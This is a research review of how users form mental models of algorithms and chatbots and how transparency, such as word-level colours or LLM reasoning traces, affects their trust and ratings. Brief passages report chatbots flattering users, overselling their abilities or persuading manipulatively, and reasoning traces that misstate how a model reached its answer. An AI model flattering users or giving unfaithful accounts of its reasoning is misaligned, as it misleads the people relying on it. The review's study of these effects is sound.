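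Some people explain a chatbot's behaviour by its intentions. A few of Degachi's participants thought that chatbots oversold their abilities because they wanted to please them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which examines manipulative chatbot behaviour, some participants saw flattering or authoritative replies as the system's attempts to persuade them. Their theories affected whether they blamed the chatbot, its designers or themselves. The office worker who credited the manager with the door display and the Facebook users who blamed their friends for missing posts had also attributed a system's output to somebody's choice. This habit may be useful with a chatbot, because a person who thinks that it wants to please her will rightly be wary when it agrees with her, whatever the actual mechanism.

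Studies of repeated chatbot use have mostly recorded how people behave and how they rate the chatbot, rather than how they think it works. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants saw a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a two-week study of a chatbot for emotional support, ratings of its helpfulness also rose, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. People's opening messages became about 3.4 per cent shorter each day, and at that rate would be more than a third shorter by the end of the study.

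The people who wrote less may have learned how little they needed to tell the chatbot, which would mean their functional mental models had improved, or they may have run out of things to say. The ratings are also hard to interpret, because people can come to like a system without understanding it better.

Logs covering longer periods raise the same problem. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examines ChatGPT histories in which people gradually brought up more varied and sensitive topics and disclosed more kinds of personal data. The paper interprets this as growing trust and reliance. But ChatGPT improved greatly over the same period, so people may have been responding to a better product rather than revising their view of the old one.

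### How common a belief is and what caused it

Interviews can uncover unexpected beliefs, such as the idea that the manager was holding a remote control, and show how people defend them. They are much worse at showing how common a belief is. One of the eight people interviewed held the remote-control theory, but even if the eight had been a random sample of office workers, the share of all office workers who believe it could be from under 1 per cent to about half.

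Large surveys can narrow that range. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors describing the Facebook and Twitter feeds. They then used two surveys of about 1,500 people each to group the metaphors into fewer folk theories. A survey like this can estimate how many people hold each theory, but it does not show how each person's theory changes.

Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, asked 63 people what they expected of chatbots before and after using one that answered questions about business travel. Some thought they could ask a general question and let the chatbot narrow it down, while others thought it would understand only specific questions.

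The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. One always answered immediately, another always worked through a fixed series of questions, and the third did either, or something in between, depending on how the person phrased the request. The adaptable chatbot succeeded in 77 per cent of conversations, compared with 57 per cent for the one that answered immediately and 44 per cent for the one that asked fixed questions. Because the assignment was random, the chatbots' behaviour is the most likely cause of the difference. People did better with a system that fitted their existing beliefs, and they did not need an explanation of how it worked.

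## Experiments on whether added transparency raises or lowers users' ratings

The travel chatbot that adapted to people's expectations succeeded most often. Expectations also affect how people rate a system, and can determine whether an explanation raises or lowers the rating. Researchers use the term "expectation violation" for the gap between the output a user expected and what she got. A student who expected 9 out of 10 for an essay and got 5 may badly want to know how the system reached that grade, while one who expected 5 may not care. Most of the experiments in this section measured trust or perceived accuracy rather than satisfaction, as did much of the research cited on satisfaction.

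### Disappointing grades

Large online courses often have students grade one another's essays. Some students grade harshly and others carelessly, so the course studied in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) used an algorithm to adjust the grades. The idea for the study came from an ordinary university class, where students with harsh graders had complained. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when the instructor announced both the original and corrected grades.

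Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to three levels of explanation. The first group saw only their grade and a statement that it came from their peers. The second group was also told in a short paragraph that an algorithm had corrected for bias and inaccuracy in the grading. The third group read that paragraph and saw their original peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them. All the students had graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted a student's expectations as violated if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the grade they received.

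The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| What students saw | Trust, grade lower than expected | Trust, grade about as expected | p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 | 0.003 |
| Grade and description of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 | 0.95 |
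| Grade, description and original peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 | 0.006 |

Students with disappointing grades reported more trust when shown the description, but less again when also shown the original grades. Kizilcec concludes that an interface should offer neither too little transparency nor too much.

He also writes that explanations made no difference to students who got the grade they expected, but their average trust was 0.48 points lower with the description than without it. Among disappointed students, average trust was 0.70 points higher with the description. Both differences helped close the gap between the two columns, but either could be due to chance in groups this small.

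Kizilcec tested the gap between the columns at each level, but not the changes within the column of disappointed students. His statistics imply that this column contains 19 or 20 people in the top row and 15 in the bottom row. If half of the middle group was also disappointed, the p-value is roughly 0.08 for the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 and roughly 0.03 for the drop from 3.72 to 2.77. The evidence that the original grades did harm is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that the description helped.

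The three levels also differed in more than the amount of information. The description told students that the algorithm corrected for harsh graders, which is reassuring as well as informative. The original grades let a student see whether the algorithm had cost her points, and seeing her original grade might have lowered her trust even without the description. Because the trust score includes students' sense of understanding, an explanation can raise it without making anyone more confident that the grade is right. The experiment did not measure satisfaction.

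### A gauge for the mood of a text

Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker ran the most detailed series of experiments on this question. Their E-meter was a web page that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. People wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience from the past week, and a gauge moved between red and green as they typed.

The model behind the gauge was trained on 6,249 diary entries whose writers had rated their own mood. It gave a weight to each of the 600 words that best predicted those ratings, then added up the weights of the ones that appeared in a text. Suppose the gauge starts at 50 out of 100, "friend" adds 4, "party" adds 3 and "angry" subtracts 15. A text with all three words scores 42, which is slightly negative even though two of the three words are positive.

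One version showed only the gauge. The other also coloured each word by its weight, with green for positive words and orange or red for negative ones. Since the model only added up these weights, the colours showed nearly everything about how it worked. The model was not very good, as its ratings were off by about 16 points on average and it could not account for context.

People can believe in an emotion gauge even when it measures nothing. In a pilot for *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017), 12 people used a gauge that moved at random. They gave it a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several tested it by typing happy or sad words and still thought it worked, and one blamed a wrong reading on not having written enough. A high rating from someone who sees only the gauge is therefore weak evidence that the system works well, and a lower rating after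 an explanation may be more accurate.

### Twelve students thinking aloud

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) first watched 12 students think aloud as they used the real E-meter. Six saw the colours as they wrote. The other six saw only the gauge until they had finished, then pressed a button to see how the E-meter had calculated the rating.

Only half of the students who started with the gauge alone formed an accurate idea of how it worked. One wondered whether it was responding to tone of voice or was a fake. Another called it inaccurate and untrustworthy, but became much more forgiving after seeing the colours. This student now understood that the E-meter scored each word separately, so it counted "best friend" as positive even in a sentence about a best friend's arrest.

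The colours had the opposite effect on a third student, the one whose "solid theory" was falling apart. This student thought the rating reflected the ratio of positive to negative words. The colours did not fit that theory because it was wrong, since a strongly negative word can outweigh several mildly positive ones. Another student had the same problem but thought about it longer and realized that the words had different weights. Losing confidence may therefore be a stage on the way to a better mental model.

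Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, also report that several students in the same 12 sessions objected when the system coloured "I" as slightly negative. The system looked mistaken to them, even though the colour accurately showed how the model rated the word and the model was right, since earlier research links frequent use of "I" to low mood.

### Colours and perceived accuracy

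The next experiment had 41 people, recruited online. The reported statistics imply that 23 saw only the gauge and 18 also saw the colours. Participants rated the E-meter's accuracy from 1 to 7. On similar scales, they rated how positive their writing was and how positive the E-meter had judged it to be. The difference between the last two ratings was the expectation violation. For example, someone who rated her text 1 ("strongly negative") and thought the E-meter had rated it 3 ("slightly negative") had a violation of 2.

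Among people who saw only the gauge, larger violations went with much lower accuracy ratings (r = −0.898). Among people who also saw the colours, the relationship nearly disappeared (r = −0.175, p = 0.488). Springer and Whittaker fitted this equation to the ratings:

accuracy = 6.991 − 1.736*V* − 1.406*C* + 1.057*VC*

*V* is the expectation violation, and *C* is 1 for people who saw the colours and 0 for everyone else. The colours therefore change the predicted rating by −1.406 + 1.057*V*, so they lower perceived accuracy when *V* is below about 1.3 points (1.406/1.057) and raise it when *V* is above that.

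However, the published figures contain a mistake. The coefficient for *V* has a standard error of 0.601, larger than the 0.441 for the interaction *VC*, which cannot happen in this kind of model. The interaction is the difference between the two groups' slopes, so it is always at least as uncertain as either slope. The p-values do not match their rows either. Dividing −1.406 by its standard error of 0.198 gives −7.1, which should have a tiny p-value, but the printed value is 0.007, which would be about right for the other coefficient.

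The two middle coefficients were most likely swapped, along with their standard errors. Switching them back makes the results consistent, including the very strong correlation among people who saw only the gauge. The colours would then change the rating by −1.736 + 1.057*V*, and the crossover would be at about 1.6 points. Springer and Whittaker's shorter account, *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), and Springer's doctoral dissertation contain the same uncorrected figures.

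The table gives the ratings that each version of the equation predicts.

| Expectation violation | Gauge only, as printed | With colours, as printed | Gauge only, swapped | With colours, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The mistake does not change the conclusion. Both ratings were whole numbers, so the violation was too, and nobody's violation could be between 1.3 and 1.6. With either number as the cutoff, the equation predicts that colours lower the rating for people with a violation of 0 or 1 and raise it for everyone else.

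Users' comments suggest why. Some whose expectations the gauge had met noticed words it had misjudged. One complained that the system treated "thrilled" as very positive in the phrase "I was not thrilled". Springer and Whittaker quote another who found family a painful subject, although the system had coloured the word green. Users whose expectations had been violated more could see from the colours that the system was at least doing something sensible. The user who complained about "thrilled" also thought the system "did a good job on the whole", so the same colours could both raise and lower one person's opinion of it.

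This pattern could have arisen without the colours changing what anyone thought of the gauge itself. People who saw only the gauge and agreed with it gave it almost full marks, so the colours had little room to raise ratings. People who saw only the gauge could also judge it only by whether it agreed with them, so the question about accuracy was nearly the same as the one about expectation violation. Those who saw the colours could also judge how dozens of words were coloured. Anyone who averaged a good overall reading with a few silly colours, or a bad reading with many sensible ones, would give a rating near the middle of the scale.

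Springer and Whittaker also say the colours lowered perceived accuracy overall, but the coefficient for *C* in this equation is the effect only on people with no expectation violation. The average effect depends on how many people had large violations. Researchers also can't randomly assign how people feel about the previous week, so people with large violations may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how subtly they wrote.

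### Before and after trying both versions

*Progressive Disclosure* also reports a larger experiment, in which people tried both versions of the E-meter. The researchers recruited 100 people and excluded 26 because of their answers to open-ended questions, which left 74. Half used the gauge alone first, and half started with the colours.

Before using either version, people watched animations of both with filler text in Latin, so that they would not judge the system by particular words. They expected the version with colours to be more accurate, giving it an average rating of 4.57, compared with 4.24 for the gauge alone (p = 0.022). The paper reports a t statistic of 5.452 for this difference, which would imply a far smaller p-value. The two figures are consistent if 5.452 is an F statistic, in which case the evidence is as modest as the p-value suggests. Some people said they would trust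 a system more if they could see how it got its answers.

After using both versions, people rated them about equally for accuracy (p = 0.24) and trust. When asked which they would rather use again, 37 chose the colours and 37 chose the gauge alone. With a sample of 74, the true share who prefer the colours could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 61 per cent, so one version may still be somewhat more popular. This question was the closest the E-meter experiments came to measuring satisfaction.

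Springer and Whittaker say that people retracted their earlier view, but the researchers did not test whether the difference in expected accuracy was larger than the later difference in accuracy ratings. Still, the initial enthusiasm for the colours clearly did not turn into a preference for them. A company that asked people which mock-ups they liked might conclude that users want more transparency, and then find that many don't like it in practice.

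Thirteen people who preferred the gauge alone said that the colours distracted them. Scores on the NASA workload questionnaire don't explain the split, because the two versions had nearly identical averages across all 74 people (p = 0.95). The questionnaire may not detect mild irritation, or those 13 may have been too few to affect the average.

Nine people, about a quarter of those who chose the gauge alone, said they did so because they thought it considered the whole text rather than individual words. Both versions used the same model. The colours had shown people how crude it was, and without them some assumed it was more sophisticated. For these nine, a worse mental model went with a better opinion of the system. Hiding the colours would please them, but they would go on believing that the E-meter took context into account.

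### When people look at an explanation

Springer's dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (2019), adds an experiment in which 53 people each used the E-meter twice. The colours appeared three times during each piece of writing, and people could study them for as long as they liked. By the end, 52 of the 53 correctly described the system as adding up positive and negative words. The experiment had no comparison group, since everyone saw the colours, but they did far better than the students who had only the gauge.

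People looked at the colours about 7 per cent longer for each extra point of expectation violation, and they looked longest the first time. If Springer recorded the times in milliseconds, as the size of the figures suggests, a typical look lasted about four seconds, and even the largest violation added less than a second. After the first look, most people said they understood the system better. Later looks added less, presumably because there was little left to learn.

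Springer and Whittaker brought together four E-meter studies in a 2020 journal article. These appear to be the studies described here, so the article does not add a replication. The evidence for the crossover comes from one system and one group of 41 people.

### Low confidence and long explanations

An explanation can also lower ratings by revealing that the system is unsure. Lim and Dey had earlier found that "why" explanations increased trust, but they later suspected that explanations might do harm when a system has little confidence in its decisions. *Investigating intelligibility for uncertain context-aware applications* (2011) tested this with an application that detected a user's location and another that recognized sounds. According to Springer and Whittaker, seeing the explanation made people question an uncertain system and agree with it less, even when it was right. When the system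 was highly certain, the explanation may have made people agree with it more.

Whether users should trust a system less when it reports low confidence depends on how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a phone is right six times out of ten when it reports 60 per cent confidence, its owner should trust those reports less than those made at 95 per cent, but disregarding them entirely would be an overreaction.

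The length and complexity of an explanation also matter. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people an input, an explanation and an output, and asked whether the output followed from the input and explanation. More complex explanations generally took longer to check and left people less satisfied. New concepts in an explanation had a particularly large effect on the time people needed. People rated the explanation rather than the system, so the ratings show that they dislike hard explanations but not that they think less of the system. AutoCoder users had a similar complaint when it showed them more of its logic.

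Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox*, measured a different drawback. They asked 557 students, mostly in business, to consider workplace decisions such as whom to hire or which supplier to use. An AI recommended an option for each. Half the students saw only a brief recommendation, and the others also saw six to eight bullet points explaining it. After each decision, students rated how much it would feel like their own.

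The students who saw the detailed reasons reported slightly less autonomy than the other group (3.73 compared with 3.84 out of 5), a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. In a random pair with one student from each group, the student who saw the detailed reasons would report less autonomy about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The researchers call the effect robust, but only two of the six decisions they tested separately showed a significant difference, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests.

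The experiment also found differences between personalities. Students who scored high on openness to experience felt slightly more autonomous with the detailed reasons, while extraverts felt noticeably less autonomous. Margondai and colleagues suggest that designers should adapt explanations to users' personalities. That seems premature because they compared many subgroups and reported no significance tests for these interactions.

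Seeing the reasons did not change what students thought of the AI. The two groups gave similar answers about how capable and confident they felt when working with it (p = 0.31 and 0.51). If this result holds, people can feel that an AI has taken over a decision without liking the AI any less.

### Studies in which ratings rose

There is also evidence that transparency pleases people. In *The Role of Transparency in Recommender Systems*, Sinha and Swearingen (2002) had people try five music recommenders. In general, people liked recommendations more, and felt more confident about them, when they could see why the system had made them.

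The result is about recommendations that people perceived as transparent. The researchers did not vary whether recommendations came with explanations. If a service suggests another album by a listener's favourite band, she can see why and will probably enjoy it. An unfamiliar suggestion is harder to explain and more likely to disappoint. Familiarity could therefore produce the same pattern even if understanding a recommendation didn't make people like it more.

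Later experiments did vary the explanation, and some also found higher ratings. Kizilcec describes one in which different kinds of explanation improved people's opinion of an online shop's recommender, including its competence and honesty. In another shopping experiment Kizilcec describes, added transparency increased neither trust nor perceived competence. According to Margondai and colleagues, Sullivan and Weger (2025) found that greater transparency improved trust, perceived reliability and understanding among 216 people. EluciDebug's users also rated the version with explanations higher, although that version had better tools too.

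In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a fake dating site to control whether people got what they expected. They randomly assigned 227 users to one of nine conditions, which combined three kinds of result with a detailed explanation of the matching algorithm, a concise one or none.

*To explain or not?*, a Penn State news article about the study, describes how the site set people's expectations. Participants, who all said they were single, answered questions about themselves and what they wanted in a partner. The site told them it normally produced five "Top Picks". Some people got five, while others got two or ten, with a message saying this was unusual.

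Detailed explanations increased trust and felt understanding among people who got more or fewer than the five matches the site had promised. Concise explanations worked better for people who got exactly five. This fits Grice-like norms of ordinary conversation, in which people don't usually ask for a long explanation of why things went as planned.

The university's article gives a slightly different account, in which people who got five matches trusted the site without any explanation, a simple one was enough for people who got ten, and only people who got two needed the details. With about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between any two conditions, around 0.8 standard deviations. The result is therefore much better evidence that expectations matter than of how much to tell someone who gets ten matches.

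The result for people who got only two matches seems to contradict Kizilcec, whose disappointed students trusted the system least when they had the most information. But the dating site explained an algorithm, while the course also showed students their original grades, which could give them something new to be angry about. The evidence is more consistent for people who got what they expected. Long explanations helped them less than short ones on the dating site, colours lowered their ratings of the E-meter, and in Kizilcec's study they trusted the grading slightly less with an explanation, though not significantly.

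The dating experiment also tested pleasant surprises, which Kizilcec could not test because few students had underestimated their grade. People who got ten matches still trusted the site more when they had an explanation. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that they may have worried that their criteria were too broad. But participants never met their matches, so the experiment tested reactions to a surprising number, not to good or bad dates. It also measured trust and perceived understanding, not satisfaction.

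Transparency can also make an experience less unpleasant. *From Opacity to Transparency* reports eight studies of job interviews. Applicants felt more stress when an algorithm evaluated them than when a person did, and were more likely to present themselves deceptively. Transparency brought both stress and deception close to the levels seen with a human evaluator. Less stress doesn't necessarily mean more satisfaction, but these results give little reason to think applicants were happier knowing less.

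### How common a drop is

Single experiments are often too small to settle this question. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled data from 90 studies and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it.

How often explanations lower trust depends on how much their effect varies between systems, as well as on that average. Suppose explanations raise trust by 0.2 standard deviations on average, but the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the effects follow a bell curve, explanations would lower trust for about a quarter of systems. If the spread were only 0.1, they would lower it for about 2 per cent.

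The pooled figure also concerns trust rather than satisfaction, so I would not use it to estimate how often transparency makes people less satisfied.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions within a single experiment. Kizilcec found no significant effect of transparency across all his students (p = 0.42), and the 74 people who tried both versions of the E-meter rated them about equally. Either result could mean that the explanation had no effect, or that it pleased some people and annoyed as many others. Preferences between the two E-meter versions were evenly split, which shows that people did not all react to the colours in the same way. Researchers could find out how many people an explanation puts off by having each person rate the system before and after seeing it. They could also include a group who rate it twice without an explanation, since some ratings will drift anyway.

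## Experiments that show users a language model's written reasoning

The E-meter's colours came directly from its model's weights, but nobody can display a large language model this way. Users can instead read the reasoning trace the model writes before its answer, but the trace may omit or misstate what determined that answer. A user can therefore understand the trace and still have a false mental model of the system.

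### Correct answers after faulty steps

Suppose a model is asked how many hair clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. It writes that half of 48 is 26, then correctly answers 72. The written steps lead to 74, so something else must have produced the answer.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines correct answers that follow invalid written reasoning, or "traces". It uses iGSM, a set of synthetic grade-school maths problems in which the researchers know every quantity and how it depends on the others, so a program can check each trace. The paper argues that if models often give correct answers after invalid traces, a trace's content is not straightforward evidence of how the model reasoned. Training may contribute, since some developers judge traces largely by whether they end in the right answer.

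A trace without mistakes can also mislead. Suppose a model favors option A because A was correct in every example it has just seen, but its trace gives a correct calculation that leads to A. A reader would think the model relied on the calculation, and would be surprised when it chose A on a question where A was wrong.

Companies also differ in what they show. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to give users summaries instead of the original traces. Users may also see a post-hoc explanation, which a model writes to justify an answer it has already given.

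### How hard raw traces are to read

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed four groups of 25 people the same five questions and answers, but gave each group a different kind of reasoning. The questions were about which facts in a passage were true at the same time. One group read raw traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces are public. Another read summaries of those traces in under 100 words, and a third read explanations based on them, both written by GPT-4o-mini. The last group read correct traces from a simple program that picked out the relevant facts.

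| | Raw R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood the reasoning" | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The first three rows are ratings out of 5, where higher is better. Lower is better in the last two rows. Raw traces also took the most effort to read. The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings must be a whole number, so they are probably averages.

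The significance tests compared the raw traces only with the program's traces. Judging by the test statistic, a random reader of a raw trace reported more mental demand than a random reader of the program's trace about 69 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The difference is real but smaller than the averages of 4.65 and 2.31 suggest. R1's traces also tend to be long, so people may have disliked the amount of reading rather than the quality of the reasoning.

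These ratings all measure how well people felt they understood. For one item, people rated whether the reasoning had helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. The program's traces got the highest score, 4.86, although no language model had written them. People evidently gave high ratings to reasoning that would justify the answer, whether or not it was related to how a model produced that answer.

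The researchers also used each kind of trace to train four small language models. R1's traces, which people found hardest to read, produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the program's traces were among the least useful. Training a model to write more readable traces might therefore make it less accurate, which is one argument for giving users a separate summary.

### Better ways to display a trace

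A better layout might help if length and disorder make traces hard to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort R1's steps into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the solution, and to summarize each phase. One display showed the phases as blocks that opened when clicked, and another arranged them along a timeline. Eighteen people used both displays and the plain text, with a different problem for each format.

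The 18 participants found the displays easier than the plain text. The median rating for ease was 6 out of 7 for the timeline and 4 for the plain text (p = 0.016). The median workload score was 12.5 out of 100 with the blocks and 20.5 with the plain text (p = 0.014). Seventeen participants preferred one of the displays, and one participant compared the plain text to "a book without chapters".

The evidence that people understood the traces better is much weaker. Their estimates of how much of the trace consisted of checking were off by 14.6 percentage points with the plain text and 0.3 with either display. The improvement with the blocks was significant (p = 0.001), but the displays showed this share on the screen. When asked to find the step where the model became confident in its answer, 13 people succeeded with the blocks, 11 with the plain text and 8 with the timeline. Their summaries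 of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either display and 1 with the plain text.

The displays did not make people significantly faster. In all three versions, nearly everyone judged correctly whether the answer was right and was confident about it, so the problems were too easy to show whether a display improves either.

Participants disagreed about what the model's repeated checks meant. In one trace, 88 per cent of the steps were refinement or verification. Some participants saw this as hesitation and became more doubtful, while most of the others linked their trust to understanding the process better. Either reaction could be mistaken if the written checks had little effect on the answer. Felder and colleagues do not claim that a trace accurately describes the model's computation, so their experiment tests only how well people understood the text.

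### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

People who only want to check an argument may not need a faithful trace. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six reasoning formats on 50 people recruited through university classes. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning in its visible output, in response to different prompts, so these were not raw traces. Every version reached the correct answer. The researchers then put one mistake into some of them, such as a wrong sum or a false premise.

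| Format | People who preferred it overall | Correct reasoning wrongly flagged | Mistake correctly located | Willingness to rely on it, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
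| General template applied to the problem | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them most. The plan was the most popular format, but it beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning by only two votes. It did much worse when people had to locate a mistake, and the gap of 38 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The false-alarm rates are less certain. Each person judged each format once in this part of the study, so each rate comes from at most 50 judgements. Even with 50 judgements per format, the difference between 7.7 and 20.8 per cent would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

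People were partly right about what helped them. The series of smaller questions got the most votes for making mistakes easy to locate, and people did locate over 90 per cent of the mistakes in that format. The formats also differed in wording and length, so the results don't show that layout alone made the difference.

Readers often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement for the six formats ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. People who read the same reasoning formed different ideas of how it worked, which is a separate problem from whether the text was faithful to the model.

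*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also tested people on flawed reasoning and found that their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. People who missed a mistake could still report high trust, which is consistent with their judging the reasoning by its conclusion.

### Deciding whether to accept an answer

In everyday use, people often cannot check a model's answer themselves. Palod and colleagues recreated this by giving five groups of 25 high-school graduates very difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

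One group saw only the answer, another saw R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw post-hoc explanations from another model, DeepSeek V3. One of these groups saw only arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference, in points | Said it helped them understand how the model reached its answer |
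|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, but they did not accept more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided arguments did, and the two groups had almost identical overall accuracy (60.5 and 60.4 per cent). For the full trace, these figures don't support the researchers' claims that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference.

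The paper compares each group with the one that saw both sides. People who saw only the answer had significantly lower odds of a correct judgement (p = 0.032). The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument (p = 0.017) and 1.40 times as high with the full trace, but the difference for the full trace was not significant (p = 0.139). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against one-sided arguments than against traces.

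People's feeling of understanding was again a poor guide to their actual understanding. V3 wrote the one-sided arguments from the question and answer alone, so they could not show how R1 had reached that answer. Participants said these arguments had helped in 83 per cent of responses, compared with 56.5 per cent for R1's own trace. Similarly, Shymanski and colleagues found that empty explanations satisfied people as much as useful ones.

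When participants found a full reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when they did not. Palod and colleagues suggest that people take plausible reasoning as a sign that the answer is right. But participants judged the answer before they rated the trace, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

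### Knowing what the model cannot see

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use their own knowledge after reading a model's reasoning. In the experiment, 752 people decided which job candidates to hire, with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The correct decisions came from a formula in which each extra point multiplied the odds of hiring by about 2.7 for education, 3.3 for experience and 4.5 for personality fit.

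For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the model could see personality fit. For the next 20, only the participants could see it, and the researchers told them that the model could not. One group saw no reasoning, another saw a version with one line of reasoning, and a third saw a version with three. The researchers had edited both versions from the model's original reasoning.

Once people could see personality fit, those shown no reasoning agreed with the model on 77.3 per cent of candidates, compared with 81.3 per cent for those shown the brief version and 81.7 per cent for those shown the long one (p < 0.001 for both). These participants knew that the model lacked the most useful piece of information, but reading its reasoning made them act on that knowledge slightly less often. The effect was small, at about four percentage points, or less than one decision in 20.

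The additional information improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 among those who saw the brief version and 15.0 among those who saw the long one. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to overtrust. But the groups that saw reasoning were already slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the model was a good idea, so their higher starting point may explain part of the difference.

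Chen and colleagues call agreement with the model "trust", but they did not measure whether people liked using it.

### Summaries, full traces and satisfaction

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) addresses satisfaction most directly. It compared answers alone with answers accompanied by a summary or full trace of the model's reasoning. It measured performance, trust and hedonic appeal, which is roughly how pleasant people find an interaction.

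*Explaining Too Much?* reports that summaries of a model's reasoning significantly increased people's trust and how pleasant they found the interaction, but people performed the same as when they saw only the answer. With a model that produced very long reasoning traces, showing the full traces made people perform worse. In every condition, people greatly overestimated how well they had done. This overestimation was linked to how pleasant they found the interaction rather than to how much they trusted the model.

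The researchers suggest that when text is easy to read, people wrongly take this as a sign that they are doing well. This is plausible, but people who think they are doing well may also enjoy the task more. Either way, a company could make users happier by adding summaries without helping them understand the model or even complete their task.

The other experiments found similar results for summaries. Bhambri and colleagues found that people considered summaries far less frustrating than raw traces. In Palod and colleagues' study, people were more likely to say that a summary had helped than a full trace, but they judged answers slightly less accurately with the summary (57.5 compared with 60.5 per cent). Chen and colleagues found that brief and long reasoning had about the same effect on agreement. People seem to find shorter reasoning more pleasant, but there is little evidence that it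 improves their judgement.

Some users may want evidence more than reasoning. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared answers that came with no explanation, step-by-step reasoning or references. People were most satisfied with the references, which let them check what the model had written but do not explain how it works. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), people who used a model to check facts also described its reasoning mainly as a way to audit answers and decide how far to trust them. They wanted the reasoning in steps, with some indication of certainty.

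Cox and colleagues tested a display that had even less to do with how a model reaches an answer. People asked a chatbot for help with a bad habit or a difficult feeling. Some saw a "thinking" message for five seconds before the reply, saying that the chatbot aimed to be supportive or to draw on expert knowledge. The researchers used the same prompt for the advice in every condition, so the message did not show how the chatbot produced that advice.

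People nevertheless saw the chatbot with supportive thinking as warm and caring, and the one with expert thinking as competent and trustworthy. They described the chatbot without visible thinking as less warm and less engaging, and some felt it had made little effort. Showing a system's thinking can therefore improve people's opinion of the system while giving them a false idea of how it works.

### Understanding the text and understanding the model

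Most of these experiments tested whether people could follow a piece of reasoning, find a mistake in it or judge a single answer. People can do all of these without a correct mental model of the system, just as a teacher can mark a pupil's written solution without knowing whether the pupil worked it out or copied it.

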